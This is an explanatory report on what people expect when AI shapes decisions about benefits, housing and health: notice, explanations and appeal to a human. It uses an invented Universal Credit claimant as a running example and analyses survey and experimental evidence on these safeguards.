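# Public expectations of notice and human appeal when AI shapes decisions on benefits, housing or health

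## What does it mean to be told about an automated decision and to appeal it to a person?

Government agencies, insurers and landlords use computer systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a medical treatment or a tenancy. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a system makes or materially shapes, whether it follows rules that officials wrote or applies a model trained on past cases. Two safeguards come up repeatedly in debate about these decisions. One is notice, which means telling the affected person that a system is or was involved. People usually call the other a right to "a human", which can mean different things, from an official who makes the decision to someone who answers a helpline.

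Notice and human appeal are relevant to systems that are already in use or being tested. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that uses AI to flag possible problems in food-assistance cases, according to Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* in Newsweek.

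Ruth, an invented claimant, works part-time, rents a flat and receives a monthly benefit. One night the agency's model gives her claim a risk score of 83 out of 100. The agency sends every claim above 80 to staff, so by morning Ruth's file is with a caseworker who has sixty files to clear that day, about seven and a half minutes each. The caseworker sees the score, reads a short summary of the file written by a language model, and suspends payment until Ruth proves her circumstances. Ruth gets a text message saying that her money is on hold.

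Since about 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a model on requests for early payments of Universal Credit. The model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold to staff, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. Payments to flagged claimants stopped until officials had dealt with the referral, according to the BBC's 2023 report *Universal Credit*.

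### Calculations, scores and generated text

Fixed rules set the amount of Ruth's benefit. Suppose they take away 50 pence for every pound she earns above £400 a month. On earnings of £600 she loses £100. If the agency has wrongly recorded £900, she loses £250, and she can find the mistake by redoing the sum with the figure on her payslip. Some rule-makers exclude plain arithmetic from their safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts systems that automate calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Draft guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is similar. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and refuses others, which only applies a choice a person has already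 made.

Even simple rules can stop people's money by mistake. New Zealand now requires some beneficiaries to re-confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reported that in 2026 the ministry fell behind with the paperwork, wrongly suspended payments to some of the people who were re-confirming, and could not say how many. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts through simple division, by averaging people's yearly income.

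Ruth's score of 83, by contrast, comes from what data-protection lawyers call profiling. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes this as analysing or predicting aspects of someone's behaviour or characteristics. A trained model compares Ruth's file with past claims and ranks it by how closely it resembles those that turned out to be wrong. The score is not a finding about Ruth and can't be checked against a payslip. A high rank also doesn't mean that the agency has probably overpaid her. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21 per cent of the DWP's targeted reviews identify a payment error. That figure describes the review programme rather than the model being trialled, but if Ruth's agency did no better, about four in five of the claimants it reviewed would have the right payment.

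Generative AI, software that composes text, wrote the summary on the caseworker's screen. The summary contains no score or recommendation, but if it omits the bank statement that Ruth uploaded in March, the caseworker may suspend her for failing to send one. The Government of Canada treats summarising client information for an officer who determines eligibility as partial automation of the decision. By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so Ruth's score might also fall outside the Colorado law.

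### Who made the decision?

A decision is solely automated when no person plays a meaningful part in it. When a system scores, ranks, flags or recommends and an official formally decides, the system is decision support. Much of the law depends on this difference. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, restricts only solely automated decisions. Britain's replacement for Article 22, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, keeps that limit by testing whether there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

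To decide whether the caseworker's part in Ruth's suspension was meaningful, the ICO would ask whether he reviewed the case while the outcome could still change, had the authority to change it, was trained to understand the system's outputs and limits, and took account of the underlying data. He would have to do this for every claimant, since occasional spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager easily meets this standard by reviewing clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. Ruth's caseworker had the authority, but she has no way of knowing whether he opened her documents in his seven and a half minutes or read only the score and the summary.

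Whether she has these rights can therefore depend on how much the caseworker took part in the decision, which she cannot see. The better the agency can show that he took part, the fewer of these particular rights she has, even though his involvement may have done little for her. Canada's federal rules avoid this problem by also covering partial automation, such as when a system gives an officer a score and the officer makes the final decision.

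It also matters which decision is meant. Ruth's case contains at least three: selecting her claim for review, suspending the payment, and later ruling on whether she is entitled to it. No person took part in the selection. The DWP has promised of its own trial, in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, that staff will always make the decisions "on cases selected", which does not cover the selection itself. In October 2026 Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), told MPs that it does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That could be true even if a model sends claims to an official for checking and the official makes the referral. A claimant who wants to know whether a computer singled her out would therefore need to ask a more precise question than whether AI refers claims directly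 for investigation. Canadian officials count launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a separate administrative decision.

### What Ruth could be told

The first thing Ruth could have seen is a public register, a published list of the automated systems a body uses. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the British government's register entry for the early-payments model, describes "a supervised machine learning classifier" that assesses the risk of each request before payment. A journalist or a welfare adviser can use that information. But Ruth would have to know that the register existed, and she could not learn from it that the model had scored her own claim.

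An agency gives people a pre-use notice before it applies the system to them. The notice might be a line on the claim form, such as "We use a computer model to choose claims for checking." The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, requires a plain-language notice on every service channel for all but the lowest-impact systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's law, a prominent public posting or a link close to the point of interaction is enough. Everyone gets the same notice, so it doesn't tell people what happened in their own cases. Ruth may also have seen it as long as two years ago, when she filled in her form.

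Notice at the decision tells a person, when the decision is made, that a system took part in it, whether the outcome is good or bad. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) says organisations should inform people when they collect the data, when the person asks, and when they make a solely automated decision. Ruth's agency could have written to her on the morning her file reached the queue, and again when the caseworker suspended payment. The agency would also notify claimants whom the caseworker looked at and cleared, who might otherwise never find out that a system was involved.

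An adverse-decision notice goes only to people who have lost something, and usually gives reasons and a way to challenge the decision. In Colorado, the notice must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and the organisation has thirty days to send it. Someone who lives on a monthly payment could miss the rent before the letter arrives. Prompt notice can also give almost no information. The DWP says it announces suspensions by text and in the claimant's online journal, according to *Risky business DWP fraud reviews*, from the charity Child Poverty Action Group. One of the charity's clients lost her payments over a doubt about her past right to reside in Britain, and the department took six weeks to ask her for further information.

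None of these notices has to explain the decision. "A computer model helped to select your claim" is a complete notice. An explanation gives the reasons for the outcome in one person's case, and the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this from a privacy policy's general description of a system. For example, someone a lender has turned down might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

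Ruth needs two explanations, because a model and an official each acted on her case. The agency could tell her that she scored 83 largely because she had moved twice in a year and opened a new bank account, and that the caseworker found no bank statement. She can answer the caseworker's reason by sending the statement. The model's reasons are much harder to contest, since both facts are true and she can only dispute whether they ought to count. The Colorado General Assembly wrote this limit into its law, which lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected but does not extend the duty to correct to opinions, predictions or scores.

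The DWP says some of its trial model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, presumably because a dishonest claimant could use them to avoid being selected. That is a reason not to list the criteria, but a weak reason not to tell Ruth that a model picked her claim.

### Whom she could reach

If Ruth says she wants a human, she might mean that a person should weigh the evidence and decide her case, using the software at most as an aid. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. Formally, Ruth already has this, because the caseworker suspended her payment under his own name.

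She might mean that a person should check the system's output before it takes effect. The output would still stand unless somebody stopped it, and the value of the check would depend on what the checker looked at. For Ruth it would have meant a caseworker who opened her uploads, or rang her, before the money stopped. In Britain, DWP's *Suspending Universal Credit* points towards this kind of check. It tells staff to consider, before they suspend, whether the claimant would face hardship, which is a serious concern because a suspension always stops the whole award. Such a check protects people who would never complain, but it takes staff time on every file, including those with nothing wrong.

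Ruth might instead want a person to review the decision at her request. The ICO calls this human intervention and warns organisations not to confuse it with human involvement, its term for a person's part in the original decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change the result, as well as access to the data the system used and any new evidence Ruth supplies. The organisation has a month to respond, or three if the case is complex. Colorado's definition adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output", though organisations have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Unlike a check beforehand, this safeguard depends on notice, because Ruth has to know that there is something to challenge.

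An appeal is the formal version of that request, made inside the agency or to a tribunal or court. Whether Ruth could appeal depends on where she lives and which decision she challenges. In Britain she could not appeal a suspension of benefit, which is listed in *Decisions against which no appeal lies* (2020). She could ask for the decision to be changed at any time or seek judicial review, according to DWP's *Suspension and termination guide*. If the department then found that she was not entitled to the benefit, she could appeal that finding, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2021). She would therefore reach a tribunal only after the department had ruled against her. In the United States the hearing is supposed to come first, because the Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that welfare recipients are due notice and a hearing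 before officials cut off their benefits.

Ruth may want something more modest, a person who answers the phone. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, describes Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in 2022 when Texas wrongly denied them food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid. Each time he phoned to ask why, he could not reach a human who could explain. A call handler might have spared him some of that. But a handler who sees only the caseworker's screen and has no power to lift a suspension cannot restore Ruth's payment. A reviewer with that power could do so the same day, without ever speaking to her.

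Ruth's agency could truthfully say that a person decided her case, that its register lists the model, that its claim form mentions automated checks and that its helpline is open until six. She still would not know that her case began with a score of 83, and she might find nobody on the helpline who could restart her payment. Which of these things do people in her position want, and which are they owed?

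## What do surveys find people want?

About three in four American adults want organisations to tell them when AI plays a part in their care or in judgements about them, and about as many want a legal right to deal with a person. In the United Kingdom, about two in three say that being able to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general, or about medicine and work, and much less often about benefits. The size of the majority depends on how the question is worded.

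### Being told

The most detailed questions about notice come from the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation that surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. It asked how important it is that a doctor or other provider "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare". Forty-four per cent answered "extremely important" and 27 per cent "very important". The main result in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) is the combined share, which is 72 per cent rather than 71 because of rounding. Only 7 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important.

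Pew then gave half the sample, 1,737 people, a list of tasks and asked whether a provider should tell them if AI was doing each one.

| What AI might do | Yes, tell me (%) | No (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Analyse medical scans | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Explain lab results | 80 | 11 | 9 |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72 | 18 | 9 |
| Order prescription refills | 64 | 25 | 10 |
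| Schedule an appointment | 56 | 33 | 10 |

The gap between diagnosis and scheduling is far larger than the margin of error, which is roughly two and a half points for half the sample. People evidently distinguished work that can change a patient's treatment from office work, although a majority wanted to hear about the office work too. Note-taking falls in between, and it is the task that most resembles the language model's summary of Ruth's file. Notes aren't decisions, but someone later relies on them. Pew's list includes nothing like the score that put Ruth's claim in the queue.

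"Tells you" can mean several things. A patient might answer yes while imagining a conversation in the consulting room, but a poster by the reception desk would also fit the wording. The published questions don't cover when the notice should come or whether it should include reasons.

Surveys also cover control over the use of AI, which goes further than notice. When respondents were offered two statements, 63 per cent chose the one about wanting more say over the use of AI in their care, and 21 per cent said they were comfortable with the say they had. Some people who want notice probably want it so that they can refuse the use of AI, and a notice that only informs them would leave them dissatisfied.

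Outside health care the figures are similar. Researchers led from Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 76 per cent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76 per cent said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77 per cent said schools should disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these. The item about companies would cover an insurer's customers, but none of the three covers benefit claimants.

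The Rutgers team filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region instead of sampling at random, then reweighted the answers to match the population. This corrects for differences the researchers can measure, but not for whatever makes some people more willing than others to take online surveys.

Survey respondents also tend to agree with a statement simply because it is put to them, a bias called acquiescence. It is probably strongest when the statement sounds reasonable and agreeing has no consequences. Rutgers reports its disclosure results as agreement and disagreement, and its three figures are almost identical, so they could reflect a firm general principle or partly a habit of agreeing. Pew's results are better evidence here because a habit of agreeing would have raised the figure for scheduling about as much as the figure for diagnosis.

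In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, released in June 2026, 75 per cent wanted to know when they are interacting with AI, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). This is narrower than notice that AI has shaped a decision. Ruth would learn that the voice on the helpline was a machine, but not that a model had scored her claim before anyone contacted her.

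People can want disclosure without expecting it. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked people in its member states how confident they were that government agencies using AI in future would achieve six outcomes. It counted answers of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as confident. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average, 34 per cent were confident that agencies would be transparent about how and where they use AI. Forty-three per cent were confident that services would fit their needs better, and 35 per cent were confident of none of the six outcomes.

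The OECD's figures don't measure how much people want transparency. Someone who gives it a 3 may care about it a great deal but doubt the government, or may not care at all. The figures suggest, however, that many people would not assume an agency will be open. This scepticism extends beyond countries with distrusted governments. More than 40 per cent of people have low confidence in their government's use of AI in Norway, Estonia and the United Kingdom, among other countries, and the OECD found that people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic about it.

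### How many people know about the systems

Most people giving these opinions have never knowingly dealt with such a system. When Pew asked whether any doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 16 per cent said yes, 37 per cent no and 46 per cent were not sure. People with postgraduate degrees were as likely to be unsure as people who had not studied beyond high school. Many of those who said no can't really have known either, since patients seldom see what software a hospital uses to read a scan. Of those who said yes, only 22 per cent thought they understood extremely or very well how providers had used it.

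Awareness of AI in benefits is also low. *How do people feel about AI?* reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, and 24 per cent had heard of it being used to judge whether someone will repay a loan, but 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life.

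The 18 per cent figure covers all adults, including many who have never claimed a benefit. Claimants may well know more, but a claimant could have heard that such systems exist without knowing that a model had scored her own file.

People's limited knowledge of AI is a reason for caution about survey answers that depend on how AI works or how often it makes mistakes. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce. People who use AI daily averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. This lack of knowledge is less of a reason to discount the wish for notice, because Ruth can reasonably want to know that a model picked her claim even if she knows nothing about machine learning.

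In the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis, people who had heard of a use of AI were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, for six of the eight uses in the survey, including benefits eligibility. This doesn't show that an agency would make people view its systems more favourably by telling them about those systems, because people who follow news about technology may have liked it to begin with.

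### A person in charge

The Rutgers team asked about hiring, parole, loans, college places and who should get a medical procedure first. In each case, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision unsupervised. Between 45 and 54 per cent said AI should have no part in these decisions at all. Thirty-four per cent would let it assist with hiring, and 26 per cent with parole, as long as it didn't make the final decision.

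Given the choice, many people might therefore reject the arrangement that the DWP promises, in which staff always make the decisions. They may be less opposed to AI in benefits decisions, however. The Rutgers release mentions neither benefits nor housing, and in a 2024 survey cited by the OECD, 40 per cent of people thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25 per cent thought it was not, and 30 per cent were uncertain. "Help process" sounds milder than "make the final call", and people may object less to a system they picture as speeding up the paperwork.

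In a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 63 per cent of respondents were not comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. Respondents also ticked their concerns about using AI to decide eligibility for benefits. Sixty per cent were concerned that welfare officers would rely on it too heavily instead of their own professional judgement, and 60 per cent that it would be less able than an officer to take account of individual circumstances. Fifty-four per cent thought it would be hard to understand how officials reached decisions, and 52 per cent thought it would be hard to say who was responsible for a mistake. Only 35 per cent were concerned that it would be less accurate than an officer.

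People seem to worry less about how often the machine is wrong than about losing an official who thinks about the case. If so, an official who only signs the decision will not reassure them much. Ruth's caseworker, who has seven and a half minutes for her case and a score of 83 in front of him, is the sort of official they worry about.

People could tick as many worries as they liked from the institute's list, so some will have ticked worries they would never have raised themselves. The 60 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many people were already worried. The difference between 60 and 35 per cent is more trustworthy, since the same people saw both items on the same list. People also chose from a matching list of benefits, where 52 per cent picked faster decisions and 39 per cent picked fewer human errors.

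The share of respondents concerned about this use of AI rose from 44 per cent in 2022/23 to 59 per cent in 2024. NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the 2024 sample, describes this as the sharpest rise for any use covered by both surveys. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland and had a different mix of respondents.

In a Johns Hopkins poll reported by The Independent, 79 per cent of Americans polled wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medical and mental health care, and the same share wanted it when an AI "decides against you". The figure was 76 per cent for legal proceedings, 74 per cent for education and essential services, and about 73 per cent for government. The government item appears to be the one about benefits offices, but The Independent describes it inconsistently, as a right to a real person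 in one place and as "legal restrictions in government" in another.

Support held up across party lines and among people who use AI daily or view it positively, so dislike of the technology can't be the whole explanation. The figures range only from 73 to 79 per cent, and the Rutgers disclosure figures are also close together. Respondents may have been expressing one general attitude rather than judging courts, schools and benefits offices separately. The slightly lower figure for government is therefore weak evidence that people see it differently.

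The reported figures don't separate people who want contact with someone who can change a decision from people who would settle for a helpline.

### Is it an appeal to a human?

The UK survey comes closer to measuring support for a formal way to challenge decisions. The institute asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and again let them choose several answers. Seventy-two per cent chose laws and regulations, 65 per cent procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61 per cent information on how AI systems had made decisions about them.

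The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, presents the 65 per cent as support for a right to appeal. That goes a little further than the question, which was about what would make people more comfortable with AI. Someone who believes she is owed an appeal, but would be just as uneasy about AI if she had one, would have no reason to tick the item, while someone else might tick it because an appeal sounds reassuring, without thinking that the law should guarantee one. People could also choose everything on the list, so the results can't show whether they would prefer an appeal to an explanation if an agency could offer only one.

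Published accounts also differ on whether the appeal would be to a human. The institute's report and press release mention only appeals against decisions, while NatCen reports that the same 65 per cent would be more comfortable if they could appeal AI decisions "to a human". The two are not equivalent, because an agency could handle an appeal with another automated check.

NatCen's version is probably the right one. The 2022/23 survey, described in *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023), offered a procedure for appealing to a human, and 59 per cent chose it. The institute plots both years' answers on one chart, which suggests that it kept the item's wording. If it did drop the human from the wording, the rise from 59 to 65 per cent compares answers to two different questions.

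People wanted to be able to challenge automated decisions before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. In research by the British consumer organisation Which? in autumn 2021, participants felt very strongly that they should keep the right to challenge decisions that AI made about them (*Using AI to make decisions about consumers*). In research for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, people thought it important to understand the criteria that AI applies to job applicants and to be able to challenge the result, as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute note.

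Fewer people expect governments to keep a human in charge. In an OECD survey, 37 per cent of people were confident that agencies using AI would maintain human oversight and final decision-making authority in critical areas, and 36 per cent were not. The question left people to decide what counts as critical, and a government might be less likely than the person who depends on a benefit to see its suspension as critical.

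### What people would give up

Hardly any of these questions mention a drawback, so most people have no reason to say no when asked whether they would like a notice, an explanation or a person to talk to. The answers show that people like these safeguards, but not how much delay, expense or error they would accept to have them.

One question in the UK survey does include a trade-off. The institute told people that AI systems often aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system reached a decision. People then chose the statement closest to their own view:

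- Accuracy matters more than an explanation.
- In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if that makes the AI decision less accurate.
- There should always be an explanation, even at some cost to the accuracy of every AI decision.
- People rather than computers should always decide, and should be able to give their reasons to whoever the decision affects.

In 2024, only 8 per cent of respondents put accuracy first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 62 per cent thought decisions should always come with an explanation, and concludes that people strongly prefer explanations to accuracy. But the 62 per cent seems to include the 37 per cent who wanted humans to decide. If so, only about 25 per cent would accept decisions by AI and insist on an explanation every time, at the expense of accuracy.

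The 37 per cent chose a statement with no mention of accuracy. Some of them may have accepted that human decisions would be worse and wanted them anyway. Others may have doubted that the machine would be more accurate, and reasonably so, since the introduction to the question describes accuracy only as an aim. The answers show that few people want accuracy at the expense of everything else, but they are weaker evidence that most would knowingly accept more mistakes.

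Between 19 and 23 March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters telephoned 1,397 US adults and asked what they would prefer if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. The poll, published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 81 per cent would rely on both AI and a human, 14 per cent on a human alone, and 3 per cent on AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. That may be part of it, but a simpler explanation is that patients might expect two readers to catch more than one would, even if one of the two is better. The question didn't say that adding a human would make the reading slower, more expensive or less accurate, so people who chose both weren't knowingly giving anything up. Only the 14 per cent who wanted a human alone clearly turned down the more accurate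 reader.

No comparable question about benefits includes the trade-offs of human review, but a pollster could write one. Suppose Ruth's agency told its caseworkers to spend half an hour on each file. A caseworker who now clears sixty files a day would clear fifteen, and unless the agency hired more staff, the other forty-five people would wait until another day. The pollster could ask whether people would still want the longer check, and then whether they would want it if their own payment were delayed. I would expect less support in the second case, at least among people with rent due.

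People might also change their minds if they had time to learn about the subject. According to the OECD, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union brought together 60 randomly selected citizens in 2024 to discuss the future of AI in the EU. A panel that small can't measure national opinion, but its members can hear evidence and debate it before they answer. The Australian government combined workshops and focus groups with two surveys, which gathered more than 5,000 responses, for a 2023 briefing on AI and the trustworthiness of public services. Both exercises covered much broader subjects than what an agency owes someone whose payment it has stopped. Discussions like these would suit that question well, because participants could learn about the drawbacks of a longer check before deciding whether they want one.

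### Differences between groups

Majorities in every group that Pew examined want notice in health care. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important* shows that 76 per cent of people aged 65 and over call notice extremely or very important, compared with 68 per cent of those under 30. The figure is 75 per cent among white adults, 67 per cent among Black adults, 66 per cent among Hispanic adults and 62 per cent among Asian adults.

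Most of the gap between Black and white adults comes from people who were unsure or gave no answer. They made up about 10 per cent of Black adults and about 4 per cent of white adults. Six per cent of each group called notice unimportant, so an agency would be wrong to conclude from the lower figure for Black adults that Black patients mind less about notice.

In a UK survey, 71 per cent of Black respondents were worried about the use of AI in assessing eligibility for benefits, compared with 59 per cent of the public. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, so the 71 per cent figure is fairly imprecise. Black respondents were also more likely to think that concerns outweighed advantages for most uses of AI, but that difference was not statistically significant once the Ada Lovelace Institute allowed for income, age and other characteristics.

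Age affects what people want from a decision as well as how strongly they want it. On the question about accuracy and explanations, people aged 18 to 34 most often said that decisions should sometimes come with an explanation even if that makes them somewhat less accurate, while people aged 55 and over most often said that humans should always decide. A benefits agency that deals mainly with pensioners might therefore meet more resistance to automation than one that deals mainly with students.

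Income makes a more consistent difference. The institute defined a low income as a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. Sixty-eight per cent of people on low incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63 per cent of the public. The figure for people with few digital skills was 69 per cent. These gaps are small, but people on low incomes also saw a less favourable balance of benefits and concerns for most uses of AI, even after the institute controlled for age, education, digital skills and other characteristics. The survey doesn't show why, but one plausible reason is that they have more to lose if a system wrongly refuses them a benefit or a loan.

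The people who most need to reach a person by phone are also among the hardest to survey. The institute interviewed 222 people by telephone, about two-thirds of whom had few digital skills, but it thinks its sample probably still includes too few such people. The Rutgers survey ran entirely online, so it could not have reached anyone who never uses the internet.

A low income is also only a rough guide to whether someone claims benefits. Someone waiting for this month's payment may judge a slower, more careful check quite differently from someone who will never have to wait for a payment. Experiments with claimants, such as those by Dong and colleagues, come closer to Ruth's position, and other pollsters have questioned renters.

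## What do experiments show about notice, appeals and acceptance?

People keep many of their preferences about automated decisions even when an experiment makes them give something up. But safeguards increase acceptance less than their popularity suggests. Being able to appeal makes an automated decision seem fairer, and job seekers prefer hiring systems that allow appeals. Yet telling people in the UK that claimants could appeal to an official against an AI's benefit decision made no clear difference to how willing they were to let the AI decide.

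That result is a problem for a widely held theory. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them, have them impartially reconsidered, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The idea owes much to the psychologist Tom Tyler. As Waldman and Martin recount in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), he found that people who lost out were still willing to comply with the law if the process was fair. According to this theory, Ruth would resent her suspension less if she knew an official would look at it again.

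Researchers measure acceptance in different ways, which partly explains why their results conflict. Someone may rate a decision as fair, or prefer one automated system to another, without wanting a machine to decide at all.

### How many mistakes is a week worth?

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK to weigh faster benefit decisions against wrongful rejections.

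The first of their three studies, in February 2022, had 987 American participants who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming welfare. Participants read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide an application, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, they marked a scale from 0, "definitely a public servant", to 100, "definitely the AI program".

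Because everyone judged every combination, the researchers could work out how much more people favoured the AI for each week it saved, and how much less for each extra error. On average, saving one week made up for a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the share of applicants wrongly rejected.

In September 2022 the team ran a similar study with 1,462 people in the UK, 48 per cent of whom claimed Universal Credit. This time officials took four weeks and the AI saved up to three. Participants gave up 5 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, about twice the American figure. One likely reason is that saving a week cuts a four-week wait by a quarter but an eight-week wait by only an eighth, although the country and the benefit also differed.

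These rates describe how people compared AI programs with each other, but don't show that people wanted any of them. When one round of the UK study offered an AI exactly as fast and accurate as an official, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the official's side of the midpoint.

The rates also depend on how participants understood the percentages. Someone who reads "5% more false rejections" might take it to mean five more people in every hundred, or a 5% increase in the number officials already reject by mistake. If officials wrongly reject 30 people in every hundred, the second reading adds only 1.5 per hundred.

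The third study, in December 2024, removed this ambiguity. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Eight hundred Americans, half of them claimants, each chose between two AI programs 30 times. They read that officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of applicants, a figure the researchers based on common guesses. The study explained what every percentage meant, for example that a 10 per cent higher chance of false rejection meant a rate of 33 per cent.

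With the numbers laid out like this, people were willing to give up very little accuracy. For each 1 per cent cut in waiting time, they tolerated a rise of about 0.2 per cent in wrongful rejections. Cutting a 40-day wait by one working week is a 12.5 per cent reduction, for which they would have accepted a rise of about 2.5 per cent. That would take the rate from 30 to roughly 30.75 per cent, less than one extra person in every hundred. An agency that quoted the 5-point figure from the UK study to justify a faster, less accurate system could be badly overstating what the public would accept.

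### Claimants and everyone else

In the first two studies, claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. The average gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. It ranged from almost nothing to about 13 points, but claimants were less willing for every combination of speed and error.

A gap of six points is modest, but a national average would largely hide it. If claimants are a fifth of the population and score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' score and 4.7 points above the claimants'. An agency that designed its system around the average would mostly be following the views of people who don't use it.

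The agency also could not safely ask non-claimants to imagine themselves in a claimant's place. Dong and colleagues had about half the participants in each study answer as they thought the other group would. In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, which means they expected claimants to be no more reluctant than themselves. In the UK, the researchers paid three pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, so they anticipated only about a quarter of the real gap between the groups. People who had once claimed another benefit, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess detectably better.

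In the UK, claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, an error that could easily be due to chance. In the US, they were off by 4.8 points. The UK result deserves more weight because the researchers registered their prediction about non-claimants before collecting the data. They did not register the first American study, and an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), describes that study's analyses as exploratory.

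In the third study, claimants were, if anything, slightly less sensitive to mistakes than non-claimants. When one program made 50 per cent more wrongful rejections than officials, claimants became 58 percentage points less likely to choose it and non-claimants 64 points less likely. This counts against the explanation that claimants are reluctant because they fear wrongful rejection more, as the people it would happen to.

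The larger difference was over speed. Halving the wait made claimants 11 points more likely to choose a program, compared with 19 points for non-claimants. Many of the claimants may already have been receiving their money, which could explain why speed mattered less to people who might seem to have the most to gain from it. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the study offered only speed and accuracy, so it can't show what those things are. It also offered no human official, so it doesn't test whether claimants dislike AI as such.

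In the third study, non-claimants overstated how much speed matters to claimants by 8.2 percentage points, and claimants understated how much accuracy matters to non-claimants by 8.0 points. These similar errors also weaken the idea that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so these studies, like the Rutgers survey, missed anyone who never uses the internet.

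### Does the promise of an appeal help?

The UK study directly tested the effect of offering an appeal. Some participants, chosen at random, read in every round that a claimant could appeal to public servants against the AI's decision. At the end, they were much more convinced than the others that an appeal was possible, but they were barely more willing to let the AI decide. The estimated effect was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), compared with 0.34 for speed and 0.44 for accuracy. The p-value was 0.21, which means that if the appeal had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

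The appeal may still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, goes further and says that information about the appeal "slightly increased trust". Participants rated how each AI program would affect their trust in the government, but the main article reports the appeal's effect only on their preferences, where it was not statistically significant. The summary's other claim, that the appeal did little to change people's basic view of AI in welfare, is better supported.

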